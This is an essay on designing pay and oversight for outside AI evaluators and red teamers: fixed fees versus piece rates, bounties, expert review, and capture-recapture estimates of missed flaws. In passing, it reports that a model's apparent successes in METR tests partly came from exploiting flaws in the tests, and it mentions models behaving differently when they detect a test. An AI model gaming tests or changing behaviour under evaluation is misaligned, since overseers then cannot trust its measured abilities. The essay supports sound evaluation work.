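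Even a careful pilot would leave a wide margin of error. Suppose a tester's hours on each task vary from week to week with a standard deviation of five hours, for reasons unrelated to pay, and each tester works one week under each set of terms. With the changes above, the 95% margin of error would be about ±1.2 for ten testers and ±0.4 for a hundred. Reducing it to ±0.2 would take nearly 400 testers, about as many as the specialised non-profits and government institutes employ on this work altogether.

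Ten testers could instead spend ten weeks under each set of terms, which would also give a margin of about ±0.4 if they all responded to pay in the same way. But Shearer's planters responded differently, with one planting 40% more trees on the piece rate and another only 1.5% more. Observing the same few people for longer can't show how other testers would respond.

Comparing whole teams under different pay terms looks close to hopeless. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names five outside bodies that have tested its models: the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Government staff could hardly accept a bonus from a developer, and METR doesn't take developers' money. That leaves two firms, and if their pay terms differed, nobody could separate the effect of pay from the other differences between them.

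Individual red teamers are easier to find. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers before releasing GPT-4o, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A group of that size could take part in a pilot, though people who test models alongside another job may respond to a bonus differently from a specialist firm's staff.

A pilot with a hundred testers would help most if the displacement rate were extreme. An estimate of 1.0, with a margin of ±0.4, would rule out a piece rate in the example. An estimate of 0.2 with the same margin would leave anything from −0.2 to 0.6 possible, so the best rate could be anywhere from 6 down to zero.

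### Does a fixed fee pay people to do nothing?

The main objection to a fixed fee is that an evaluator who earns the same however little she does may do very little. In the two-task example, this is correct for an evaluator with no motivation of her own. With k = 0.5, no noise and m = 0, she does no work on a fixed fee, and the surplus is zero. With a piece rate of 4, she does 4 units of test work, worth 16 to the client at a private cost of 8 to her, so the surplus is 8. She does no probing under either contract.

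With some motivation, she does 0.67m units of each task on a fixed fee. A piece rate of 4 still eliminates probing as long as m is no greater than 4, because the test work leaves her unwilling to do anything more for free. She then does m + 4 units of test work. The surplus under each contract is:

Fixed fee: 9.33m + 0.67m²

Piece rate of 4: (m + 4)²/2

A fixed fee and pay for counted work are equally good when m is about 1.44, and the fixed fee is better above that. At this threshold, an evaluator on a fixed fee is close to idle, doing about one unit of each task, whereas a client who could direct all her effort would ask for 11.4 units of probing. The fixed fee still does as well as pay for counted work because the little probing she does is worth so much. If a unit of probing were worth 40 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 0.32.

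In this example, a client who doubts an evaluator's motivation can do worst by compromising on a small piece rate. When m is 1, the fixed fee gives a surplus of 10 and a piece rate of 4 gives 12.5, but a piece rate of 1 gives only 8. The small rate is enough to make the evaluator stop probing, but it produces little test work in return.

How much less people work on fixed pay depends on the job. Shearer's planters averaged 1,256 trees a day on a piece rate and 1,037 on a fixed wage, so they planted about a sixth less on the fixed wage. But they had a supervisor and knew they normally worked on piece rates, so a permanent fixed wage could have a different effect. The village teachers in Rajasthan, who had nobody watching them, missed 42% of days on flat pay. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices are probably more like the planters, and those who work alone from home may be more like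 the teachers.

An evaluation firm on a fixed fee may also assign its staff to other clients' work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the less a worker's pay depends on performance, the more her employer should restrict her outside activities. A salesperson on commission loses money whenever she attends to private business, so her employer can leave her free to do so. By contrast, a firm on a fixed fee loses nothing, at least at first, when its best tester works on another client's project. The contract can therefore name the testers and reserve their time for the engagement. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that it is often easier to ban an outside activity than to limit it, which is why many offices forbid personal phone calls instead of rationing them.

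### Minimum requirements

A client can also pay the fixed fee only if the evaluator completes a minimum amount of counted work. The effect depends on how the minimum compares with what the evaluator would have done anyway.

In the base example, with m = 10 and k = 0.5, the evaluator chooses to do 6.67 units of test work on a fixed fee, so a minimum at or below that level changes nothing. A minimum of 10.67 units has the same effect as a piece rate of 3. She does 10.67 units of test work and cuts her probing to 4.67, and the surplus falls from 160 to 150. A regulator who approves a contract because it has no piece rate could easily miss a quota that does the same damage.

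Requiring a low minimum of test work protects against idleness. The table compares the surplus from a plain fixed fee, a piece rate of 4, and a fixed fee that requires at least 4 units of test work.

| Own motivation, m | Fixed fee | Piece rate of 4 | Fixed fee with a minimum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 34 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| 10 | 160 | 144 | 160 |

The minimum does as well as the piece rate with an idle evaluator and as well as the plain fixed fee with a motivated one. It has a drawback with evaluators in between: when m is 3, the evaluator would choose to do 2 units of each task, but the minimum makes her do 4 units of test work and only 1 of probing. A client who can't judge an evaluator's motivation might still accept this drawback, because the minimum avoids the worst outcome of each alternative.

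The client can set the minimum somewhat below the lowest count from earlier fixed-fee engagements that it found satisfactory. It shouldn't raise the minimum to match each year's total, because evaluators who expected this would do less work to keep the minimum low, and the minimum would gradually turn from insurance into a quota.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer that can measure an activity without error can get whatever level of it it wants without exposing the worker to any risk. A client that knows how many test runs it needs can therefore order that number. It should also specify which tests it wants, because an evaluator can meet a requirement for "1,000 runs" by repeating the easiest task. Requiring five runs of each of 200 listed tasks prevents this.

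An upper limit on test work can encourage probing in the same way. If the client limits the evaluator in the base example to 5.33 units of test work, she does 7.33 units of probing, the same as under the negative rate of −1, but she doesn't have to pay for her own test runs. A limit on documented prompts would only encourage her to leave some out of the log. A limit on automated runs is easier to enforce if they take place on the client's own computers.

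### Matching the pay to the engagement

| | Favours a fixed fee, perhaps with a low minimum | Favours pay for counted work |
|---|---|---|
| What the client wants to learn | Whether the model has dangers that nobody has described | Whether the model still passes known tests |
| Value of one more counted unit | Drops quickly after the early runs | Stays about the same |
| Source of the extra time | Probing or checking results | Software, or time that would otherwise be idle |
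| Earlier work on fixed fees | The evaluator followed useful leads without being asked | The evaluator did little |
| Padding | Easy and hard to detect | Hard, because the client chooses and rechecks the tests |

The conditions in a column don't have to occur together. For example, a firm may have idle staff and still be looking for unknown dangers. A fixed fee with a minimum and reserved staff time would probably suit such a firm better than a piece rate.

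The right to publish can strengthen the case for paying for test work. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare managers of fast-food restaurants owned by the chain, who typically have no explicit incentive pay, with franchisees, who keep at least 90% of their sales. Franchisees also benefit if the restaurant gains value, so they already have a reason to look after it. A bonus for this month's sales might lead a manager, who doesn't share in that gain, to neglect the restaurant.

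An evaluator who builds her reputation by publishing discoveries is somewhat like the franchisee. If her reputation gains 7 from a unit of probing and the client gains the remaining 3, the best rate for test work in the example rises from −1 to 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, because she already has a strong reason to probe and might otherwise skip the dull runs. This argument applies less to evaluators who may not be allowed to publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require assessors to submit publications for the company's approval.

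A client sometimes has good reason to fund computing power generously even when it shouldn't pay the evaluator a piece rate for labour. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which using ten times as many tokens improved a model's performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest token budget. The client can reimburse computing costs without a profit margin, so the evaluator can afford long runs but earns nothing from adding pointless ones.

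Pay for counted work makes most sense for regression testing, in which an evaluator reruns a fixed set of tests after each model update to check that nothing has got worse. Each update makes the old tests informative again. The client chooses the tests, so the evaluator can't inflate the count with easier ones, and probing isn't part of the job. OpenAI similarly recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed when the purpose is to compare systems.

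The price still has to cover checking the results. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator paid only for completed runs would have no financial reason to do such a review. The client can define the paid unit as a run with a checked result and recheck a random sample itself.

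If the client fixes the number of runs, a price per run amounts to a fixed fee, since the evaluator can't earn more by doing more. A unit price is useful mainly when neither side knows how much work there will be. A developer that expects between ten and thirty updates in a year could pay a set amount for each update tested, and the evaluator couldn't increase the number of updates.

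## Arranging exploratory work that cannot be counted

A fixed fee gives an evaluator no financial reason to neglect probing, but it also gives her no added reason to do it. In the two-task example, she did 6.67 units of probing on a fixed fee, while a client that could direct all her effort would have asked for 17.33. A client can try to close this gap by changing who does the probing, what else the evaluator works on, or how it judges and rewards the probing.

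### Separate jobs for test runs and probing

A piece rate for test runs can't draw a tester away from probing if somebody else does the probing. Holmstrom and Milgrom study this idea in a model with two equally able workers and many small tasks. The employer can divide the tasks between them however it likes and set a separate rate for each. Every task has a performance measure that depends partly on luck, and how burdensome each worker finds the work depends only on her total hours.

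Their Proposition 5 states that the employer should never pay both workers by the results of the same task. Suppose two testers share the work on each of forty tasks, and a client pays both of them by the results. The client could instead put each tester in sole charge of some of the tasks, divided so that each tester works the same total hours and each task gets as much attention as before. Each tester's pay would then depend on luck only in her own tasks, and the client would no longer have to compensate two people for the same risk.

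By Holmström's rule for rough measures, a tester who can move her hours freely needs the same rate on every task, so one badly measured task lowers the rate for her whole job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 6 shows that it is best to give one worker all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest, even when the two workers are identical. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks gets weaker incentives and works less. Probing is the extreme case because it has no usable count, so the person who does it should get a fixed fee.

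Suppose each tester's private cost is ½·(T − 10)², where T is her total hours. She willingly works ten hours, and each further hour costs her more than the last. An hour of test work is worth 4 to the client and an hour of probing is worth 10, but the client can use only ten hours of probing.

| Arrangement | Test work | Probing | Benefit | Private cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists on fixed fees | 10 | 10 | 140 | 0 | 140 |
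| Two generalists on a piece rate of 4 | 28 | 0 | 112 | 16 | 96 |
| A test runner on a piece rate of 4 and a prober on a fixed fee | 14 | 10 | 156 | 8 | 148 |

Separating the jobs adds 8 to the surplus, because the test runner works four more hours, worth 16, at a private cost of 8. The piece rate does no harm here, although it ruined the generalists' probing.

The gain is only about 6%, though, and it depends on how much probing the client needs. If the client could use 15 hours of probing, two generalists would do all 15 and spend their other five hours on test work, for a surplus of 170. The specialists would still produce 148, because the prober stops at ten hours. With these numbers, separate jobs are better only if the client needs no more than about 11 hours of probing. This is less of a problem with a larger team, since the client can hire as many probers as it needs.

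Separate jobs can also make the probing worse, because the prober doesn't see the test runs. In the engagement described at the start, a tester noticed during a failed run that the model had opened a file it had no reason to open. A test runner on a piece rate who saw this would have earned 4 for spending the next hour on more runs and nothing for mentioning the file. If the prober finds 8% less per hour without such hints, the advantage of separate jobs disappears. The prober could read the test runner's transcripts, which a generalist who watched the runs wouldn't need to do, but the advantage also disappears if this reading takes more than 48 minutes of her ten hours.

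A client can reduce this loss by letting the prober request some of the runs and by paying the test runner a flat amount to talk with her each day. Software that picks out unusual transcripts would help too. But someone still has to notice when a broken set-up causes a series of failures, and that part of the test runner's job isn't counted.

Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge these limits, writing that their model "exaggerates the principal's ability to group tasks". Their example is output and quality, which often depend on the same worker at the same moment. Their model also leaves out tasks that make each other easier, so it misses the client's loss when test results no longer guide the prober. They offer no evidence from workplaces that tried separate jobs. The case for separation is therefore strongest when the test runs need little judgment and their results rarely suggest a new lead.

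### Limits on other paid work

A client that pays a fixed fee has more reason to restrict the evaluator's other paid work, as noted earlier. Proposition 3 in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper gives a rule for clients that can ban an activity but can't limit it. The client should allow an activity only if the time the evaluator would spend on it is worth more to her than to the client.

Suppose an hour of the tester's work is worth 10 to the client. She has been invited to give a talk, and preparing it is worth 22 an hour to her at first, falling by 11 with each hour she spends. She would stop after two hours, having gained 22. She could also consult for another company, which is worth 18 an hour to her at first, falling by 3 with each hour. She would stop after six hours, having gained 54. The client would lose 20 from the talk and 60 from the consulting, so it should allow the talk and forbid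 the consulting, even though the consulting is worth more than twice as much to her. The client can raise her fee by 54 to make up for the ban and still gain 6.

The ban on consulting would no longer be worthwhile if the client could measure her work and pay her 4 an hour for it. She would stop consulting after about 4.7 hours, once it was worth less than 4 an hour. Her gain by then, 51, would exceed the client's loss of 47. Proposition 4 also implies that when work is harder to measure, the client should pay a lower rate for it and forbid more of the alternatives. On this view, some rigid rules in bureaucracies are a sensible response to work that managers can't measure.

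Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support in studies of the electronic components industry by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein. Companies in that industry can employ their own salespeople or use independent representatives, who may also sell other manufacturers' products. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure one person's sales. This fits the theory if employers can keep their own staff from selling rival products more easily than they can restrict independent firms. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer a different explanation, that a company with its own sales force keeps its customers' goodwill. Neither explanation shows that the restrictions made anyone do more of the unmeasured work.

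A ban on other work frees the evaluator's time but doesn't control how she uses it. She may spend the hours on scripted runs if she finds them easier, or not work at all. The ban is also hard to enforce on a freelance red teamer who works from home. And it makes the evaluator more dependent on one client, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requirement that independent evaluators not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

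The rule also leaves out effects on anyone other than the client and the tester. If the outside work is an evaluation of another developer's model, the public loses whatever she would have found, and only a few hundred specialists do this work. A ban on outside work during a three-week engagement does little harm of this kind, but a year-long exclusive contract with a large developer could do a good deal.

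### Bounties for verified findings

A bug bounty avoids the problem of unseen effort by paying only for a result. The client describes the kinds of flaw it wants reported and pays anyone who demonstrates one, usually on the condition that nobody else has reported it first. Software companies have used bounties for security flaws for many years. A bounty for an AI model might pay for a prompt that reliably gets the model to ignore its safety rules.

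A bounty can attract many people who would never sign an evaluation contract, and it costs little if they find nothing. The variety of people may matter, since research on software testing suggests that combining different testers helps more than combining different techniques. A bounty also rewards probing directly, because it pays the same whether the finder used a script or a hunch.

A bounty has to be large when dangers are rare. In the earlier illustration, where one model in five was dangerous, careful work raised the chance of a finding from 6% to 16%. If careful work costs the evaluator an extra $5,000 in time, the bounty has to be at least $50,000 to make that work worthwhile. If only one model in fifty were dangerous, careful work would raise the chance from 0.6% to 1.6%, and the bounty would have to be at least $500,000. These figures assume that the evaluator doesn't mind risk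 and has no competitors. An evaluator who needs a steady income, or who fears that someone else will report the flaw first, would want more.

Even with a large enough bounty, a careful evaluator earns nothing in 84% of engagements when one model in five is dangerous. Most of those clean results are correct, and a client deciding whether to release a model needs them as much as it needs the findings. The client also learns little from an unclaimed bounty, because it can't tell whether a hundred skilled people searched for a month or ten tried for an afternoon.

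Bounties also encourage testers to pursue flaws that are easy to prove. Suppose a tester has two leads, each worth a $5,000 bounty if she can prove it. The first might yield a prompt that defeats the safety rules, and she has a 50% chance of demonstrating it in a day. The second might show that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, but she would need four days and would have a 20% chance of satisfying the judges. The first lead earns her $2,500 a day on average and the second $250. To make the leads equally attractive, the client would have to offer $50,000 for the second kind of flaw, which it can do only if it anticipated that kind of flaw when it wrote the bounty's rules.

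Bounties also make testers compete. A bounty hunter gains nothing by telling her rivals about a dead end, as a salaried tester can tell her colleagues, so they may all explore the same one. Bounties seem best suited to known types of flaw that anyone can confirm by repeating a prompt. A client looking for dangers that nobody has described can use a bounty to add searchers, but must still pay someone for searches that find nothing.

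### Pay that tolerates early failure

An employer can reward results without rewarding them immediately. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) studies a worker who chooses between two methods in each of two rounds. The conventional method has a known chance of success, and the new one has an unknown chance. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success shows that it is probably better than the conventional one. Her employer sees whether she succeeded but not which method she used.

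Suppose a worker has two rounds, and the conventional method succeeds half the time. Half of all new ideas are sound, and a sound one succeeds 90% of the time, while the rest never work. A new idea therefore has a 45% chance of succeeding in the first round. If it succeeds, the worker knows it is sound and uses it again. If it fails, she goes back to the conventional method. She can expect 1.13 successes over the two rounds, compared with 1 if she never tries anything new.

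Trying something new is worthwhile for the employer, but it may be harder for the worker, and ordinary pay for success gives her only a weak reason to do it. The table compares a contract that pays 100 for every success with one that pays nothing for a success in the first round alone, 100 for a success that follows a failure, and 211 for two successes.

| Contract | Average pay if she tries the new idea | Average pay if she repeats the old method | Reward for trying the new idea |
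|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for each success | 113 | 100 | 13 |
| 211 for two successes, 100 for a success after a failure | 113 | 78 | 35 |

The second contract costs the employer no more when the worker explores, but it almost triples her incentive to explore. Two successes in a row are good evidence that she found something better, while one early success is more likely to come from the old method. Manso finds that when a new approach is very likely to fail at first, the employer may even have to pay for an early failure. The employer also pays for later success, because otherwise the worker could collect the payment for failure by doing nothing.

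The employer also has to commit in advance. Manso proves that a series of short contracts can't replace a long one, and sometimes can't get the worker to explore at all. The threat of dismissal after a failure discourages idleness but also pushes the worker towards the conventional method.

#### The lemonade stand

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory with 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location and the lemonade's recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a fairly profitable way to sell in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was by the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so a person who moved there would usually lose money at first.

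The main comparison was between people who earned a fixed wage, half of all their profits, or half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. Two other groups were paid half of their profits from the last ten rounds, but their game ended after ten rounds if their early profits were too low. One of these groups received a payment if the game ended early.

| Pay | Share who ended at the best location |
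|---|---|
| Half of profits in all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of profits in the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, with a threat of early termination | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment on termination | 65% |

The figures for the last two groups cover only people who got through the first ten rounds. The threat seems to have made people explore less. People facing it tried locations outside the business district in 47% of the early rounds, compared with 82% without it.

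People on a fixed wage explored, but less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds, and they spent less time on each decision. They also split into people who recorded everything and people who recorded nothing, which fits the idea that a fixed wage relies on each person's own motivation.

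For a client who can measure only activity, the most relevant comparison is between the fixed wage and the share of all profits. The fixed wage did better, 60% against 40%, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time if the two contracts had the same effect. The result for delayed rewards was stronger, but it depends on an exact report of each round's profit, and a client of AI evaluators usually has nothing comparable. The participants also earned about $24 for an hour's work and had no professional reputation to protect.

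#### Longer horizons

A longer record makes results somewhat more informative. With the same illustrative figures as before, and a different model each time, this is how often each kind of evaluator would have found at least one danger:

| Number of engagements | Careful evaluator | Careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6% |
| 4 | 50% | 22% |
| 10 | 83% | 46% |

A client who decides on renewal after one engagement would almost always be judging a record with no findings. After ten engagements the record is more informative, though a careful evaluator would still have a 17% chance of having found nothing. The client could therefore contract for several engagements at a fixed fee, judge results only late in the contract, and guarantee a final payment even if it doesn't renew.

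*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that gives scientists time and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The government grants had short review cycles and predefined deliverables, and were hard to renew after a failure. The charity's scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved into new areas after they joined the programme.

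The charity tries to choose people who are about to do outstanding work, so some of its scientists might have moved into new areas without its funding. Azoulay and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting the comparison group to resemble the charity's scientists and by comparing changes over time, but they can't adjust for promise that only the selectors noticed. Scientists also publish their results, and other researchers show which ones matter by using them, whereas an AI evaluator's clean report is tested only if someone else examines the same model.

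Tolerating failure over several years also protects evaluators who aren't trying, so the client needs some other way to distinguish a good search that found nothing from a poor one.

### Expert review of plans and debriefs

Another experienced tester can often recognise a good search even if it found nothing. Before a session, the evaluator writes down a few leads and why each seems worth following. Afterwards she explains to a reviewer what she tried, which leads she dropped and why. The reviewer judges whether her decisions made sense given what she knew at the time. She shouldn't be marked down for departing from the plan, since probing involves changing course.

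But reviewers tend to judge the search by its result. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 89 audit seniors at two large accounting firms to assess a fictional junior auditor. Audit seniors supervise junior staff, and all 89 had done such assessments before. The junior noticed that a client's revenue figures didn't fit the other evidence, investigated, and went well over the time budget. Half the seniors read that the investigation uncovered a significant misstatement in the accounts, and the other half read that it led to an innocent explanation.

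Sam had done the same thing in both versions. On a scale from −5 to +5, where zero meant that Sam had met expectations, the average mark was 3.26 when there was a misstatement and 1.65 when there wasn't. The seniors still rated the fruitless investigation above expectations, but they gave it about half the credit. The marks were almost the same as in the original 2016 experiment, which had 96 participants.

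This bias could matter a lot when findings are rare. If reviewers of AI evaluators gave the same marks, a careful tester who found something in 16% of engagements would average about 1.9, and would look slightly worse than a colleague who reliably earned 2 for tidy scripted work.

Several plausible remedies failed. For some of the seniors, Brazel and colleagues added a note to the budget file explaining why Sam had needed the extra hours. The note made those seniors more likely to see the overrun as a normal cost of an audit, but it didn't reduce the gap between the marks. In the original experiment, *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, juniors who consulted their supervisor along the way got better marks overall, but they still lost credit if they found nothing. According to the International Federation of Accountants, the gap appeared even when the supervisors had approved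 the extra work. Auditors also expect their supervisors to judge them this way, which gives them a reason not to look into something odd.

Rewarding a fruitless search can backfire. Shipman (2021) reports on three experiments by Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer, who rewarded auditors who had spent extra time on justified scepticism but found no misstatement. The reward could make the auditors less sceptical on later tasks, even when those tasks contained warning signs. The researchers think the auditors saw the reward as an unexpected gain and became more cautious about taking another risk.

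Other research is more encouraging. In an NC State report on a related study, Brazel says supervisors who reward appropriate scepticism whatever the result seem to develop staff who are more likely to detect and report signs of fraud. Such supervisors may simply be better at training people. But if surprise explains why the rewards backfired, always giving credit for a sensible search should avoid the problem, because staff would come to expect the credit. A client who wants to reward fruitless searches should therefore say so at the start and keep to it.

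In all of these failed remedies, the supervisor still knew the result. A client could instead ask the reviewer to grade the search before learning how it ended. The reviewer would read the plan and the log up to each important decision, judge whether to follow the lead or drop it, and only then see what happened. This should remove the effect of knowing the result, although the audit experiments didn't test it. It would be hard in a small team, where everyone hears about a discovery within minutes.

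Reviews also take time away from probing. If a tester spends one of her ten hours on plans and debriefs, the other nine must be 11% more valuable to make up for it. Reviews might achieve this, because explaining a lead to a colleague can expose a weak assumption. But a tester who writes well may earn better marks than one who searches well, and a reviewer may prefer leads that resemble her own past discoveries. Using two reviewers with different backgrounds would reduce the reviewer's bias but double the cost.

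If the client ties a bonus to the marks, Holmström's rule for rough measures suggests that the bonus should be small and that pay for test runs should be no more attractive than the bonus. The marks may be more useful for deciding whether to renew a contract after several engagements. They would then provide the evidence of a good search that Manso's kind of contract requires, which a clean report can't provide.

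### Keeping part of the criteria secret

An evaluator who knows exactly what the client will reward can concentrate on that and neglect the rest. Teachers handle a similar problem by keeping exam questions secret, so that students have to study the whole syllabus. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when it makes sense to keep pay criteria hidden in the same way.

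In a model by Ederer and colleagues, a worker has two tasks and finds one easier, but her employer doesn't know which. The employer wants a reasonable balance between the tasks. If it announces fixed rates for both, the worker favours the one she finds easier. They prove that no announced linear contract, or menu of them for her to choose from, gets both kinds of worker to do some of each task. The employer can instead write two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random. It tells the worker both formulas but not which one will apply.

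Suppose a client scores a tester's scripted work and has experts score her probing, and each hour she spends on either earns one point. After she finishes, a coin toss decides which score pays $20 a point. If she spends all ten of her hours on scripted work, she gets either $200 or nothing, while five hours on each gets her $100 for certain. Both choices average $100, so a tester who dislikes risk will divide her time.

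The arrangement in the example can also fail. A tester who doesn't mind risk has no reason to divide her time, and will do only scripts if she finds them even slightly easier. A consulting company with hundreds of contracts is likely to behave the same way, so secrecy should work better on individual testers than on large firms. A risk-averse tester also wants more pay for accepting uncertain terms. Ederer and colleagues show that announced terms are always better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't care much about balance. Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task.

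Their paper is theoretical, but they describe real cases of workers and organisations gaming published criteria. American law schools, for instance, cut full-time enrolment to raise the average test scores that count towards a well-known ranking. Such cases show that published criteria can cause harm, but not that hidden criteria would have worked better.

The model's greatest limit for AI evaluation is that it assumes the employer can measure both tasks. If the client has no score for probing, there is nothing to put a weight on, so hiding the weights can't help. Secrecy can only supplement expert review. The client could announce that reviewers will examine three sessions in detail, or that they will look at either the choice of leads or the checking of failed runs, without saying which. The tester then has a reason to do both well in every session.

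The client must make a new choice each time, because a tester who learns that reviewers always pick the longest session will put her effort there. It should also record the choice in advance with an independent party. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a report could pick the criteria on which the evaluator happened to do badly, and the evaluator would have reason to fear this.

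## Recognising distorted effort during an evaluation

A client can look for signs that pay is distorting evaluators' effort. The following four come from the multitask model and from experience with software inspection, and nobody seems to have tested them on AI evaluators. Each also has an innocent explanation, which the client should check for before complaining or changing the pay.

### Four signs in the log

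Suppose a team logs 400 prompts in its first week, 700 in its second and 1,100 in its third, while the number of new kinds of problem it finds falls from five to two to none. The team may be padding the log, the model may have only seven kinds of problem, or the team may have spent the third week measuring how often a known problem occurs. The client can have an outside tester spend two days on the same model using a different approach. If she soon finds several new kinds of problem, the team probably stopped looking too early.

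A client can spot this pattern only if it tracks more than the total. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures an automated attacker by how many unique, confirmed weaknesses it finds per unit of time, how many of six threat categories it covers, and how far its attacks differ from known ones. When the testers are human, someone outside the team should decide what counts as a new kind of problem, because a team that wants a good record can split one problem into three.

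Totals bunched just above a threshold are another sign. If a contract requires 500 documented prompts and eight of the last ten engagements ended with between 500 and 510, testers are probably stopping because they have met the requirement. In software inspection, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) warns that requiring a minimum number of faults can tempt inspectors to find only enough to pass. The innocent explanation is that the test plan had about 500 items. To check which explanation is right, the client can lower the minimum to 400 for some engagements without changing the plan. If the totals fall to just above 400, testers were working to the minimum. The client should then read the last hundred prompts from the earlier engagements to see whether they were worth writing.

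Near-duplicate prompts may be padding, but a careful tester also rewords prompts to learn whether a refusal depends on the exact wording. She should be able to say what each variation was meant to test, and she should report the variants as a group. A tester who is padding the log usually lists them as separate tests.

Even prompt variants written in good faith add less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the client should divide the total number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ. A thousand prompts in families of 25 provide about as much evidence as 294 independent prompts if the correlation is only 0.1, and about as much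 as 77 if it is 0.5.

Kaur also points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each depending on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed. A client that counts each prompt as a separate test will therefore overstate the evidence from exploratory probing, even when the tester did it well.

The most worrying sign is a promising lead that a tester dropped after one attempt. She may have dropped it because further work would have slowed her paid count, because she recognised a harmless software fault, or because her one attempt settled the question. The client can ask for her reasons, then choose ten dropped leads at random and give another tester half a day on each. If nine produce no findings, the first tester's judgment was probably good. If four produce findings, she is dropping leads too soon, though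 this still doesn't show that pay is the cause. A less skilled tester would show the same pattern on a fixed fee, so the client should compare her work with her earlier work under different pay terms.

### Estimating what two teams missed

A client that hires two teams to examine the same model can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many in a later catch are marked. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted the method for inspections in 1992.

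Suppose one team reports 12 flaws, another reports 10, and 6 appear in both reports. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain unseen.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If a reviewer decides that one of the six shared flaws is really two different ones, the overlap falls to 5 and the estimated total rises to 24. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman that corrects a bias in small samples. It adds one to each number before the calculation and subtracts one at the end, which gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 = 19.4. The usual margin of error runs from the 16 flaws already found to about 25, so up to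 nine may remain.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams use the same list of attacks, they will find and miss the same flaws. The large overlap then makes the search look nearly complete.

Differences in difficulty have a similar effect even when the teams work separately. A model might have 10 easy flaws, each of which a team finds 90% of the time, and 30 hard ones, each of which a team finds 10% of the time. Each team would find 12 flaws on average, and they would share 8.4, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 17, which suggests that one or two flaws remain, when about 24 do.

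The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on cyberattacks and the other on biology, they will share few findings however thorough they are. False reports raise the estimate too, because two teams rarely make the same mistake. A client should confirm the findings first and give both teams the same scope, but encourage them to use different methods.

Evidence from software inspection suggests caution with two teams. Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on inspections of documents with known faults. The estimators were generally too low, and none was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even one of the better estimators was typically 27% too low. With four or more, the methods that worked best were those that account for some faults being harder to find than others.

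El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic because they judge an estimate by whether it leads to the right decision about inspecting again. Suppose inspectors found 20 of 30 faults and the company requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 faults in total is 20% too low, but the company would still be right to accept the inspection, because the inspectors found 67% of the faults, not the 83% the estimate implies, and both figures exceed 57%. In their simulations, Chapman's version gave better decisions than never inspecting again. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent decision is whether to pay for another week. An estimate that many flaws remain is a good reason to continue, but an estimate that few remain is a weak reason to stop, because the most common errors make the estimate too low.

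Capture–recapture also needs enough findings to compare. It could be useful for prompts that defeat a model's refusals, since testers can find dozens of them. Evaluators can't learn much from it about a rare dangerous capability if neither team found one.

### Planted flaws

A client can measure part of an evaluator's probing directly by planting a flaw and seeing whether she finds it. In the earlier illustration, a careful evaluator found 80% of dangers and a careless one 30%, but a clean report was weak evidence of which kind the client had hired because most models were safe. If the client plants a flaw of similar difficulty, a miss lowers the chance that the evaluator is careful from 50% to 22%. If she instead finds the planted flaw in each of three models, the chance rises from 50% to 95%.

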